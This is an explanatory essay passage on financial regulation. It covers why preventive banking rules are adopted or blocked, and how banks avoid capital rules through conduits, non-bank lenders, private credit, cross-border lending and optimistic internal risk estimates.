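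Homeowners bore much of the loss. At the peak in 2003, about 103,000 of them owed more than their homes were worth, according to Yiu in *'Spicy policies' helped fortify Hong Kong's market, save homeowners from negative-equity trap*. Many buyers also seem to have avoided the limit, presumably by borrowing from developers or other lenders it did not cover. Norman Chan, then head of the HKMA, said in South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong's banks are in better shape than 1997* that many buyers in 1997 had needed to put down only 10%.

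### Capital buffers that officials must choose to raise

Duarte Neves describes Spain's provisions as an inspiration for the countercyclical capital buffer, which the Basel Committee included in Basel III in 2010. The buffer lets national regulators raise banks' capital requirements by up to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets in a boom and remove the increase in a downturn. Although the buffer was created in response to a crisis, officials who raise it have to act on a forecast, while the banks are still doing well.

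Many officials did not raise the countercyclical capital buffer. The Federal Reserve left its buffer at zero throughout the long expansion before the pandemic. The Bank of England announced an increase in March 2016 but cancelled it that July, after the vote to leave the European Union. It later raised its buffer to 1%, and Hong Kong raised its to 2.5%. Both therefore had a buffer to release when the pandemic began, while regulators who had waited for clear signs of a boom did not.

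Several countries have since set the buffer above zero even in ordinary times, including Britain, Ireland and, in 2025, Spain. Their officials no longer have to recognise a boom before they start building a reserve. Spain's formula had achieved the same thing in 2000.

### The American rule on early intervention

The FDIC Improvement Act of 1991 followed the savings and loan crisis, but it addressed a problem that Congress expected to recur. Supervisors had kept insolvent savings and loan associations open in the hope that they would recover, and the losses had grown. In 1988, the economists George Benston and George Kaufman had proposed requiring supervisors to act when an institution's capital fell below fixed levels. Congress adopted a version of this, known as prompt corrective action.

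Once a bank's capital falls below 8% of its risk-weighted assets, it must limit its growth and submit a plan to raise more capital. If its equity falls to 2% of total assets, regulators normally have 90 days to close it or take control, though they can extend the deadline.

Regulators still acted late after 2007. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that every bank that had gone through this process since 2008 and then failed had cost the deposit insurance fund money. Relative to the banks' assets, the losses were about as large as at failed banks that had not gone through the process.

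The main weakness is that reported capital falls only when a bank records its losses, which may be long after the trouble starts. Washington Mutual, the largest bank ever to fail in the United States, still ranked as "well capitalized", the top category, when regulators closed it in September 2008, as did Silicon Valley Bank in 2023.

Officials could also get around the rule. In May 2008 a senior regulator let IndyMac, a Californian mortgage lender, count $18 million received that month as if it had arrived in March. This kept IndyMac in the top category. It failed in July, costing the insurance fund more than $10 billion.

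The rule may have helped despite these failures. Regulators told the auditors that it encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly, and a study of failures would not include banks that raised money early and survived.

### Derivatives and the near collapse of LTCM

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. By the late 1990s banks and investors were trading huge amounts of derivatives privately, with little federal oversight. In May 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, asked for public comment on whether this market needed new rules. The commission asked about fraud, disclosure, capital requirements for dealers and the use of clearing houses.

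The heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission publicly opposed Born the same day. They disputed her commission's authority over these contracts and feared that its questions could cast doubt on whether existing ones were legally enforceable. The large dealers also opposed her.

Events seemed to prove Born right within months. Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund whose partners included two Nobel laureates in economics, had started the year with less than $5 billion of capital. It had borrowed more than $100 billion, and its derivatives had a face value of over $1 trillion. Russia defaulted on its debt in August, markets moved against the fund, and by late September it had lost about nine-tenths of its capital. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York feared that a sudden collapse would spread losses across Wall Street, so it brought together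 the fund's main lenders and trading partners. Fourteen of them put in $3.6 billion and took control.

LTCM was a near miss, since the danger was obvious but few people outside the fund lost much. In October Congress responded by barring the commission from making new rules on these derivatives until the following March. A law passed in December 2000 exempted most of them from regulation by the commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The successful private rescue probably made this easier, because opponents of regulation could argue that the market had dealt with the problem.

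The face value of privately traded derivatives grew from about $72 trillion in mid-1998 to more than $670 trillion in mid-2008. That September the government rescued AIG, an insurer that had used derivatives to guarantee mortgage securities and could not meet its trading partners' demands for cash. Congress did not require many derivatives to go through clearing houses until 2010.

Born's case is the strongest example of rules coming only after a disaster, though she had only asked questions and had not yet proposed a rule. The kind of derivative that ruined AIG was still rare in 1998, so rules written then might not have covered AIG's contracts.

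### The mortgage powers that the Federal Reserve left largely unused

The Federal Reserve was slow to respond to subprime mortgages, the riskier loans made to borrowers with poor credit, even though it had the authority to act. The Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994 required it to prohibit unfair or deceptive mortgage lending by banks and other lenders. Consumer groups warned about abusive loans throughout the following decade. Around 2000, Edward Gramlich, a member of the Federal Reserve's board, privately urged its chairman, Alan Greenspan, to send examiners into the lending companies that banks owned. Greenspan opposed the idea because he doubted that examiners would catch much and worried that stricter oversight would reduce legitimate lending to poorer borrowers.

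The Federal Reserve extended its rules on high-cost mortgages in 2001, and its economists estimated that the extended rules might cover up to 38% of subprime loans. Lenders changed their interest rates and fees to stay under the thresholds, and the rules covered only about 1%, according to the official inquiry into the financial crisis. In July 2008, after the subprime market had collapsed, the Federal Reserve issued broad rules that required lenders to check that subprime borrowers could afford their loans.

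### Crypto-assets in Europe and the United States

The European Union started writing rules for cryptocurrency before the industry's largest failures. Facebook announced plans for a digital currency, Libra, in 2019, and European finance ministers feared that a private currency with so many potential users could threaten financial stability and governments' control of money. In September 2020, the European Commission proposed a law that would require trading platforms to get a licence and keep customers' assets separate from their own. It would also set reserve requirements for stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar.

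Negotiators agreed on the law's main terms on June 30, 2022. Seven weeks earlier, the collapse of TerraUSD, a large stablecoin, and a linked token had wiped out about $40 billion. That collapse may have hurried the negotiators, but the proposal was already 20 months old when it happened. The exchange FTX failed in November 2022, with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing, and the European Parliament approved the law in April 2023. FTX's failure cannot explain the law, because negotiators had settled the main terms more than four months earlier.

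The United States had no law on crypto exchanges when FTX failed, and Congress passed none in 2023 or 2024. Prospect's *A right good scandal* (2026) reports a survey in which 31% of Democrats blamed the collapse on a lack of regulation, against 14% of Republicans. Among those who had first heard the news from outlets that leaned their way, the figures were 42% and 12%. Many Republicans saw FTX's founder, a prominent donor to the Democrats, as an isolated wrongdoer. Voters who had lost little themselves had no shared reason to demand new rules.

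In July 2025 Congress passed a law on stablecoins, the GENIUS Act, with votes from both parties. For every dollar of stablecoins it issues, a company must hold a dollar in cash, short-term government debt or similar assets. Much of the crypto industry had lobbied for the law, hoping that legal status would attract customers, as aviation leaders had hoped in 1926. The act does not regulate exchanges such as FTX. TerraUSD's collapse had shown why reserves matter, so the act was partly a response to a past failure, but the industry's support probably did more to get it through Congress.

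### Why successful prevention is hard to see

A list of well-known cases will contain too many failures, because a crisis that rules prevented is hard to notice. If the Federal Reserve had used its mortgage powers in 2001 and subprime lending had stayed small, rejected borrowers and lenders would have complained about the rules, and nobody could have pointed to the crisis that did not happen. Historians might now describe the rules as an overreaction. We have evidence that Spain's and Hong Kong's rules helped only because a severe shock came anyway and tested them.

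To get around this, researchers can compare banks that the same rule affected differently, as in the Spanish study, or simulate what would have happened under a looser rule, as with Hong Kong's mortgages. The comparison shows which banks did better but not whether the country avoided a crisis, and the simulation's accuracy depends on the model. Researchers can also study one country over a period long enough to include many rule changes and several crises.

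Mahmood did this with the index of American bank regulation. The index uses articles that six newspapers published within five years of an important banking law. For each year, Mahmood counted the articles about laws that tightened regulation (*R*) and about laws that loosened it (*D*), and calculated:

index = ln((*R* + 1) / (*D* + 1))

A year with 99 articles about tightening and 9 about loosening scores ln(100/10), or about 2.3. If the numbers are reversed, it scores −2.3.

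Mahmood found that bank failures in one year were the only significant predictor of tighter regulation in the next, after controlling for the president's party, economic growth, inflation and interest rates. This supports the claim that rules are more likely after disasters. Bank failures also tended to be worse five to ten years after regulation was loosened, particularly rules on lending, while more recent changes had no clear link to failures. Mortgage lending rose in the five years after lending rules were loosened, which suggests how the damage builds up, but looser lending rules still helped to predict failures after controlling for credit growth.

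Tightening, by contrast, had no significant link to failures five to ten years later. The index is therefore better evidence that loosening rules is dangerous than that tightening them prevents crises. A separate analysis found long calm periods after tightening, but regulation usually tightens just after a crisis, when the weakest banks have already failed and the survivors are cautious. Some calm would probably have followed anyway.

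The American results depend on only four episodes of serious bank failures since 1926, and the five other countries in the study share many of the same booms and shocks. The index measures how much newspapers wrote about recent laws, so it can miss old rules that are still in force and quiet decisions not to enforce them.

In *The Long and Short of U.S. Bank Regulations*, Mahmood (2024) argues that rules are loosened in calm periods for the same reason that preventive rules are hard to pass, which is that the costs of regulation are immediate and the benefits are delayed. Press coverage may add to the pressure, since Mahmood's analysis of the wording of news articles found that laws loosening regulation received more favourable coverage.

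### What the adopted rules had in common

| Case | Could officials act without a new law? | Recent crisis of a similar kind | Who would feel the cost first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish provisions, 2000 | Yes | At home, early 1990s | Bank shareholders | Adopted |
| Hong Kong mortgage limit, 1991 | Yes, by agreement with banks | At home, 1980s | Home buyers | Adopted |
| EU crypto law, proposed 2020 | No | Smaller crypto failures | Crypto companies | Adopted |
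| US derivatives rules, 1998 | Disputed | None on a large scale | Derivatives dealers | Blocked |
| US subprime mortgage rules, before 2008 | Yes | None | Lenders and poorer borrowers | Mostly unused |
| US countercyclical buffer, before 2020 | Yes | At home, 2008 | Bank shareholders | Left at zero |

Officials in Spain and Hong Kong were helped by having existing authority, because they did not have to persuade a legislature. But the Federal Reserve had authority over both mortgages and its capital buffer and made little use of either power. The European Union did pass a new law, though for a young industry that few voters depended on.

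The cost of a rule also mattered, especially if the public noticed it. Spain's provisions took 15% to 20% of banks' net operating income, but this cost appeared in the banks' accounts rather than in borrowers' mortgage payments. Hong Kong's limit affected home buyers directly, but the banks had agreed to it. The Federal Reserve's critics wanted it to restrict loans that were helping poorer families buy homes, and the harm those loans did to the families was not yet obvious.

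Spain and Hong Kong had also suffered banking crises within about a decade before adopting their rules, so someone who believes that rules only follow disasters could call these rules late responses. Spain's crisis, in the early 1990s, was too distant for its rule to count as crisis-driven if the limit is a few years, and officials were reacting to a new boom. Still, they might not have recognised the danger so early without the old crisis. They also used that crisis to decide how large the fund should be, which is a large part of why it was too small in 2008.

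## Studies of banks moving business beyond the reach of a rule

Even a rule that officials adopt in time can fail if banks move the business it covers somewhere else. The economist Edward Kane studied this problem for more than thirty years and called the pattern the "regulatory dialectic". A government imposes a rule, firms find a way around it, the government writes a new rule, and the firms start looking again. *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking* (Kane 2012) distinguishes evasion, which breaks the rule, from avoidance, which obeys the rule's wording but defeats its purpose and which a government usually cannot punish.

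In *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, Kane (1981) expected firms to stay ahead because they can avoid a rule faster than governments can write the next one. Kane argued that the gap widens when technology and markets change fast, because bank managers adapt better than agencies do. Kane offered this as a hypothesis to explain American banking in the 1960s and 1970s, and did not measure how fast either side moved.

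Delay matters because officials dislike undoing what many customers already use. Kane's example is a network that American banks use to get around the limit on deposit insurance, which applies to each depositor at each bank. The network splits a large deposit among many banks so that each piece falls under the limit, which lets one customer insure as much as $50 million. Its founders included a former Comptroller of the Currency and a former governor of the Federal Reserve, and more than 3,000 institutions had joined by the time Kane wrote.

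The economist Merton Miller argued in *Financial Innovation* (1986) that regulations and taxes were the main impulses behind the successful financial innovations of the previous twenty years. One such tax was a 30% US withholding tax on interest that American companies paid to foreign bondholders, which gave those companies a reason to borrow dollars in Europe through subsidiaries. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Miller doubted that any earlier twenty-year period had seen even a tenth as much financial innovation. He expected the pace to slow.

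Financial innovation didn't slow over the next two decades. Banks built huge markets in credit derivatives and mortgage securities while Congress was removing many of the old restrictions, so rules can't be the only cause of innovation. Kane also accepts that most products designed to avoid a rule give customers something they want, which makes avoidance hard to tell apart from ordinary competition. To separate the two, researchers need to compare banks, places or periods in which the same rule was more or less of a burden.

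### Caps on deposit interest

Events in 1969 and 1970 fit Kane's cycle almost exactly. In 1969 market rates were above the 1933 caps on deposit interest, so the large New York banks could no longer pay enough to keep their big corporate deposits. The caps did not apply to dollars deposited in London, so the banks' London branches took dollar deposits at market rates and lent the money to their head offices. This borrowing roughly doubled during the year. In the autumn the Federal Reserve began requiring reserves against further increases in the borrowing, and in 1970 it lifted the cap on many large short-term deposits.

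Small savers could not open an account in London, but from the early 1970s they could buy shares in a money-market fund, which pooled their money to buy Treasury bills and other short-term debt. In 1981 Treasury bills paid about 14%, while banks could pay no more than 5.25% on an ordinary savings account. The funds grew from about $4 billion at the end of 1977 to more than $200 billion in late 1982.

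That December banks began offering a new account without a cap, and the funds lost about a fifth of their assets within a year. This reversal is good evidence that the cap had caused much of the funds' growth. It also suggests that removing a rule does not bring all the business back to banks, since most of the money stayed in the funds. Even with the cap, savings accounts and small time deposits still held more than $1 trillion in 1982, partly because regulators had let banks offer some certificates with market-linked rates since 1978.

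### Guarantees to vehicles funded by short-term paper

By 2007 money-market funds were the main buyers of a product that banks had designed to get around a different rule, the capital requirement in Basel I. A bank set up a separate company, known as a conduit, to hold loans and securities that typically matured in three to five years. The conduit paid for them by selling commercial paper, which is debt due within about 30 days, and it repaid the old paper by selling new paper. Investors accepted this because the bank promised to pay them if the conduit could not.

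The type of promise determined how much capital the bank needed. Regulators treated a "credit guarantee", which covered any loss, as if the bank still owned the loans. They treated a "liquidity guarantee" as a promise to provide cash during a temporary shortage, because it did not apply once the conduit's assets were in default. For 100 of ordinary corporate loans, an American bank needed:

- Loans on its own balance sheet: 100 × 100% × 8% = 8 of capital
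- Liquidity guarantee to a conduit, before 2004: 0
- Liquidity guarantee to a conduit, from 2004: 10% × 8 = 0.8

(Many conduits also had a small credit guarantee covering 5% to 10% of their assets, so in practice the bank often needed between 0.4 and 0.8 even before 2004.)

The bank still bore nearly all the risk. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, explain that banks defined "default" by something slow to happen, such as a downgrade to a low credit rating. Half of the commercial paper matured within 28 days, so investors could almost always get their money back before the guarantee lapsed.

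Acharya and colleagues used the rating agency Moody's records of nearly all conduits from 2001 to 2009, and the accounts of 126 large American and European banks. If banks were trying to avoid the capital requirement, those with little equity should have used liquidity guarantees most, and the researchers found that they did. On average, a bank's liquidity-guaranteed paper equalled 25% of its equity, and this share fell by about 10 percentage points when the bank's ratio of equity to assets rose by 2.6 points. Credit guarantees gave investors almost the same protection but did not reduce the capital a bank had to hold, and the researchers found no such link between a bank's equity ratio and its use of them.

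The timing of the market's growth also fits. Enron had hidden debts in vehicles similar to conduits. After it collapsed in 2001, the American accounting board moved to put conduits back on banks' balance sheets, and the market stopped growing. In July 2004 bank regulators confirmed that conduits' assets would not count towards the risk-weighted capital requirement. Liquidity-guaranteed paper from commercial banks then grew from $500 billion that September to $900 billion in July 2007.

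American banks also had to meet a leverage ratio, which used the accounting board's definition of total assets. To get round it, they sold outside investors notes that covered a conduit's expected loss, about 0.1% of its assets. That was enough to take the whole conduit off the balance sheet, although the bank kept the risk of any larger loss.

Spain and Portugal required banks to hold the same capital against a conduit's assets as against their own, and their banks sponsored no conduits. Two countries are a small sample, but they show that regulators could close this gap without waiting for a new international agreement. The rule did not protect Spain's banks from large losses on the property loans they held on their own books.

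On August 9, 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Investors then refused to renew conduits' paper, and the market shrank from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December. The weaker the bank's promise, the likelier investors were to lose money:

| Bank's promise to investors | Capital per 100 of loans before 2004 | Share of all paper, January 2007 | Share of that paper in default by end of 2008 |
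|---|---|---|---|
| Credit guarantee | 8 | 13% | 0% |
| Liquidity guarantee | 0 | 61% | 0% |
| Liquidity guarantee, but conduit may delay repayment | 0 | 19% | 7.4% |
| Liquidity guarantee on only part of the vehicle's debt | 0 | 7% | 16.6% |

If the conduits' assets lost 5% to 15% of their value, sponsors lost $68 billion to $204 billion and outside investors lost only $2 billion to $5 billion. The loss rates are assumptions, since most banks published no figures, but share prices also suggest that sponsors bore losses. Over the three days around August 9, shares in a bank whose conduits were as large as its equity returned about 1.1 percentage points less than shares in a similar bank with no conduits.

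Acharya and colleagues also estimated whether the conduit business would have existed without the gap in the rules. Shareholders expect about 5 percentage points more than a safe return, so holding capital equal to 8% of assets costs a bank an extra 0.4% of assets a year. The few banks that disclosed their income from conduits earned about 0.1% of assets a year, so they would have lost 0.3% if they had held full capital.

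Most bank lending stayed inside the rule throughout. Citigroup, the largest sponsor, had $93 billion of commercial paper outstanding in its conduits, equal to about 5% of its $1.9 trillion of assets. But that was slightly more than its core capital of $91 billion, and the conduits of the Dutch bank ABN Amro were more than twice as large as its core capital. Moving a small share of business outside a rule can therefore do great damage if the losses come back to the bank.

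### Mortgages after 2008

After the crisis, American mortgage lending shifted toward companies that take no deposits and so fall outside most bank regulation. *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2017) used records of most home loans in the country to show that these companies' share of new mortgages rose from about 30% in 2007 to 50% in 2015. Among loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which serves borrowers with weaker credit, their share rose from about 45% to 75%.

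Buchak and colleagues compared counties to find out how much regulation had contributed to this. For each county, they averaged the rise in local banks' capital ratios between 2008 and 2015, weighting each bank by its share of the county's mortgages in 2008. They built similar measures for three other burdens and looked at where non-banks had gained most. The table shows non-banks' extra gain in a county one standard deviation more exposed to each burden.

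| Burden on local banks | Extra rise in non-banks' share (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Building up capital | 3.4 |
| Lawsuits over earlier mortgage lending | 2.0 |
| Basel III's limits on counting mortgage-servicing rights as capital | 1.9 |
| Closure of a lenient regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision | 1.2 |

Each of these differences is modest compared with the average county's rise of about 20 points. Buchak and colleagues' larger estimate is that regulation explains about 60% of non-banks' growth and online technology another 30%. That estimate comes from a model of how lenders compete and depends on the model's assumptions. It also defines regulation broadly enough to include lawsuits over past loans, and a bank that leaves a market because of those lawsuits is not really avoiding a rule.

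The evidence from prices is also mixed. Traditional non-banks charged about 0.03 percentage points less than banks for similar loans, while online lenders charged 0.13 points more. If non-banks had grown only because they escaped costly rules, we would expect a bigger discount. Sarto and Wang (2023) propose another cause, the long fall in interest rates. Banks' main advantage is cheap deposits, which are worth most when other lenders pay high rates to borrow. As rates fell, banks lost much of that advantage, and would have lost it under the old rules too.

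As mortgage lending moved from banks to non-banks, taxpayers were still exposed to much of the risk of default. Banks kept between 30% and 50% of the mortgages they made, but non-banks sold nearly all of theirs, increasingly to the government-controlled Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. By 2015, nearly 80% of online lenders' loans had some kind of government guarantee.

Non-banks' reliance on selling loans also limits how far they can replace banks. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) found in *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking* that non-banks take business from banks where loans are easy to sell, but not where the lender has to keep them, as with mortgages too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy.

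### Private credit

Lending to mid-sized companies has also moved from banks to private credit funds, which raise money from investors such as pension funds and insurers and lend it directly to companies, many of them owned by private equity firms. *Examining the Relationship Between Bank Lending and Private Credit* (Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, 2025) put the sector at $1.71 trillion. *Bank Capital and the Growth of Private Credit* (Chernenko, Ialenti and Scharfstein, 2025) gives a figure of $2.8 trillion for business loans at American commercial banks, so a great deal of business lending is still subject to bank rules.

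Many bankers blame capital requirements. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, said private credit firms were "dancing in the streets" over the Basel III endgame. If he is right, the funds should have less capital than banks. Chernenko and colleagues tested this in a February 2026 draft of the same work, using 111 business development companies, a type of fund that has to publish its holdings. Under the capital rules for banks, the median fund had capital equal to 36% of its risk-weighted assets. In the Federal Reserve's severe recession scenario, the funds would still have had 30% on average, against 9.9% for the banks in its 2024 stress test.

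Capital rules do seem to have influenced how banks take part. A loan to a risky mid-sized company has a risk weight of 100%. A loan to a vehicle that holds many such loans can qualify for 20%, if the loans are worth sufficiently more than the debt. Banks typically lend such a vehicle about 65 for every 100 of good-quality loans it holds:

- Bank lends 100 directly to the companies: 100 × 100% × 8% = 8 of capital
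- Bank lends 65 to a vehicle holding the same loans: 65 × 20% × 8% = 1.04 of capital

The bank charges the fund about 2.65 percentage points above a benchmark rate, compared with 6.5 points for the companies. But each unit of the bank's capital supports five times as much lending to the fund as to the companies, so the bank earns about twice as much on that capital before losses and costs.

This resembles the conduits in that the bank finances the same companies with much less capital, but here the fund's investors lose money first. With a conduit, the bank paid for almost any fall in the value of the loans. Here, for every 100 of loans, the investors would bear the first 35 of losses before the bank lost anything. They are also less able to withdraw their money suddenly, because funds that allow withdrawals usually cap them at 5% of shares a quarter and can suspend them. This is the clearest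 case in which much of the risk left the banks along with the business.

Other findings complicate that conclusion. Business development companies make up only about a fifth of private credit, and although Chernenko and colleagues think other funds are similar, nobody has systematic data on those funds' borrowing. Earlier research by Davydiuk, Marchuk and Rosen, which they cite, found that lending by business development companies had partly replaced bank lending in response to stricter regulation. *Private Credit Markets* (2026), a survey of the research, leaves open whether the sector's growth is an efficient division of labour or arbitrage that merely shifts risk to unregulated lenders. The funds' lobby group argues that private credit neither replaces bank lending nor moves it out of banks, because firms that use private credit are more likely to borrow from banks as well (MFA's *New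 study finds private credit complements bank lending*). But a growing company may borrow from both, so this does not show how much banks would have lent under lighter rules.

Banks' lending commitments to business development companies rose from about $10 billion in 2013 to more than $50 billion in 2025, according to a Boston Fed report described in American Banker's *Study shows growing bank entanglement with private credit*. The report concluded that the banks would generally be safe even in a severe downturn, since these funds must repay them first. A Federal Reserve analysis found that banks' commitments to private credit as a whole were $300 billion (Garwood, 2025, *Federal Reserve Study Reveals Explosive Growth in Bank Lending to Private Credit*).

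A bank and the funds it finances can also lend to the same company. When First Brands Group filed for bankruptcy in September 2025 amid allegations of fraud, its creditors included several of the largest banks and some business development companies. The Office of Financial Research (2026), which monitors financial risks for the US Treasury, said such losses might prove isolated but raised wider concerns about loan quality.

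### Lending across borders

A bank can sometimes escape a rule by changing its supervisor. Before the crisis, Countrywide, a large American mortgage lender, moved from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency to the more lenient Office of Thrift Supervision without leaving the country or changing its business. The thrift office depended on the firms it supervised for funding and advertised its leniency to attract them.

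Countries can compete in the same way. *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (Houston, Lin and Ma, 2012) compared bank flows between pairs of countries with the difference in their rules, and found that banks sent more money from strictly regulated countries to lightly regulated ones. The link was much stronger when the receiving country was rich and protected property and creditors well, so a country could not attract large flows through weak rules alone.

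*When the Cat's Away the Mice Will Play* (Ongena, Popov and Udell, 2013) examined lending by 155 banks to 9,613 firms in 16 countries, mostly in eastern Europe. Banks whose home countries restricted their activities more tightly had lower lending standards abroad. Higher capital requirements at home had a similar but weaker effect. Both effects were stronger when the home supervisor was less effective, which suggests that a country can limit this problem by watching its banks' foreign business more closely. Both studies measure how flows and standards differed at the margin. Neither shows that most lending moved, and most banks still do the bulk of their business at home.

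### The case against one rule for every country

The obvious remedy is for every country to adopt the same rule, which was one aim of the Basel accords. Romano (2019), in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation*, warns that a common rule closes the gaps between countries but leads banks everywhere to make the same mistake.

Romano's main evidence is the low risk weight that regulators gave to highly rated mortgage securities before 2008. With $8 of capital, a bank could hold $500 of these securities but only $200 of ordinary mortgages. The weight for mortgages had been reasonable in the 1980s, when banks lent mainly to people with good credit. By the mid-2000s, many of the securities contained subprime loans but still had top ratings, so banks needed very little capital to hold them. Banks held more of them than insurers, pension funds or hedge funds did, and the banks'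 holdings were more concentrated. Conduits sponsored by foreign banks issued $412 billion of the $714 billion of dollar-denominated commercial paper from all commercial banks' conduits. A collapse in one country's mortgage market therefore hurt banks in many others.

Banks would have held more mortgage securities than a pension fund did under any rules, because banks created and traded them. Romano also accepts that bankers tend to copy one another, because a manager who fails along with everyone else is less likely to be blamed, and a government is more likely to rescue many banks than one. Still, when a shared rule favours one asset, banks are more likely to herd into that asset.

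A shared rule is also slow to correct, because the Basel Committee's members from 28 jurisdictions have to agree on any change. Romano would let a country depart from the accord if other members reviewed its plan first and then monitored the results. Banks in different countries would then have reasons to hold different assets, and regulators could see which rules worked better. Romano objects less to a worldwide leverage ratio, because it requires the same capital for every asset and so does not push banks towards any of them.

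Spain and Portugal's treatment of conduits is a good example of what such variety can achieve, but they departed from common practice by being stricter. A country that asked to be more lenient might attract the cross-border lending that Houston, Lin and Ma measured, and the reviewers would have to decide whether it was running a useful experiment or trying to win business. Romano's own account of Basel gives some reason to doubt that the reviewers would be strict. Basel's definition of core capital included doubtful items that mattered to Japanese, American, French and German banks, and when the committee tightened the definition in 2010, it limited those items but kept them all.

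## Studies of banks changing what the rule measures

A bank can also weaken a rule without moving any business. Every capital rule depends on a number, such as the estimated risk of a loan or the bank's size on a certain date, and the bank usually supplies that number. If it lowers the number while the risk stays the same, it obeys the rule but holds less capital than regulators intended. A measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it, a problem economists call Goodhart's law after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

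### Default estimates that set the risk weight

In the simpler version of Basel II's internal models, a bank estimates only one thing for each company it lends to, the chance that the company will default within a year (*PD*). A formula then gives the capital needed to survive all but the worst year in a thousand, as the Basel Committee (2005) explains in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions*. For a loan lasting 2.5 years, it comes to:

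capital per unit lent = *L* × (*D* − *PD*) × *m*

*D* = N[(G(*PD*) + √*R* × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − *R*)]

*L* is the share of a loan that the bank loses in a default, usually 45%. *D* is the share of similar borrowers that would default in the very bad year. *R* describes how closely companies' fortunes move together, and *m* adjusts for the length of the loan. The formula calculates both *R* and *m* using *PD*. N is the standard normal distribution function and G is its inverse. The formula subtracts *PD* from *D* because banks are supposed to cover the losses of an average year from their income and provisions.

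Suppose a bank lends 100 and lowers its estimate from 1% to 0.5%:

| Step | *PD* = 1% | *PD* = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults in the very bad year (*D*) | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss in that year (100 × *L* × *D*) | 6.31 | 4.40 |
| Less the loss in an average year | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Adjustment for the loan's length (*m*) | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Capital required | 7.39 | 5.57 |
| Risk weight (capital ÷ 8%) | 92.3% | 69.6% |

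These results match the risk weights in *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), an annex to the accord. Halving the estimated probability of default cuts the capital requirement by a quarter, so a bank with 8 of capital could lend 144 instead of 108. Small changes in the estimate have the largest effect on the safest loans. Cutting it from 0.10% to 0.05% lowers the risk weight by a third, while cutting it from 5% to 4% lowers the risk weight by only 7%.

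A low estimate may be correct. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, checked this using loans of at least €1.5 million in Germany. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45 adopted the models from 2007. Supervisors approved the models one group of loans at a time, so for several years a company could have loans from two of these banks when only one bank's estimate affected that bank's capital requirement. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default.

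For the same company in the same year, estimates were 22% to 29% lower where they affected capital. For a typical loan, that reduces the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. Behn and colleagues also compared the estimates with actual defaults up to 2012, dividing the loans into four equal groups:

| Bank's estimate of the yearly default chance | Capital per 100, using the estimates | Capital per 100, using actual default rates |
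|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 13.5 | 14.3 |

Banks estimated that, on average, 0.06% of the loans they rated safest would default each year, but 0.53% did. Using actual default rates would have raised the capital these banks needed for the unsecured part of their loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. This figure may overstate the problem, because the period included a deep recession and the estimates are meant to describe average conditions. But banks underestimated defaults in every year of the sample, including during the recovery. The comparison of loans to the same company is better evidence of what the rule changed, and it suggests a much smaller effect.

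Behn and colleagues found that banks charged more interest on the loans under the new rule, although they reported less risk, which suggests the banks knew these loans were risky. The risk estimates were also lowest at banks that were short of capital, which had the most to gain. Optimism could explain some of the gap even if every bank was honest, because the bank that is most optimistic about a company will often offer the best terms and win the loan. But an optimistic bank should charge less interest, so optimism doesn't explain the higher rates.

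The errors in the banks' estimates were concentrated in loans made after the reform. Banks did not simply reduce their estimates for old loans, which supervisors would probably have noticed. Behn and colleagues think loan officers may have left out unfavourable information that was hard to verify, such as doubts about a company's managers. They do not accuse the banks of fraud.

American data show a similar pattern. Several banks often share one large loan, and supervisors collect each bank's estimate of its risk. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared the estimates of 15 very large banks between 2010 and 2013. On average, one bank's estimates were 25% below the median for the same loans, and another's were 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk, especially for private companies, which outsiders know less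 about. The gap in estimates between banks with low and high capital could reach one percentage point, enough to change a typical loan's risk-weighted value by a third.

Plosser and Santos compared banks' estimates with each other, so a low estimate could have been the right one. Some of the banks were also still testing their models, which did not yet affect their capital requirements. But the estimates of banks with little capital were also worse at explaining the interest rates those banks charged, which would be odd if the banks were merely more relaxed about risk. *Banking on Disagreement*, a later paper by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues that uses similar data, attributes the differences to banks' models and private information as well as their incentives.

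### Reported trading risk

Banks also use models to measure the risk of the securities they trade. A bank reports a "value at risk", a loss it should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Under the rules until the 2010s, its capital requirement for trading was at least three times a ten-day version of this number. A bank could lower the number by using past prices from a calm period or a less cautious method of simulation, and banks with less capital have tended to choose less cautious methods.

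Daily trading results make these reports easier to check than default estimates. A breach is a day on which the bank loses more than the reported amount. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate model should produce about 0.63 breaches. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly reports from large American, European and Canadian banks. The average was 0.54 breaches per quarter, slightly below the expected rate, but it was 0.09 from 2002 to 2006 and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009.

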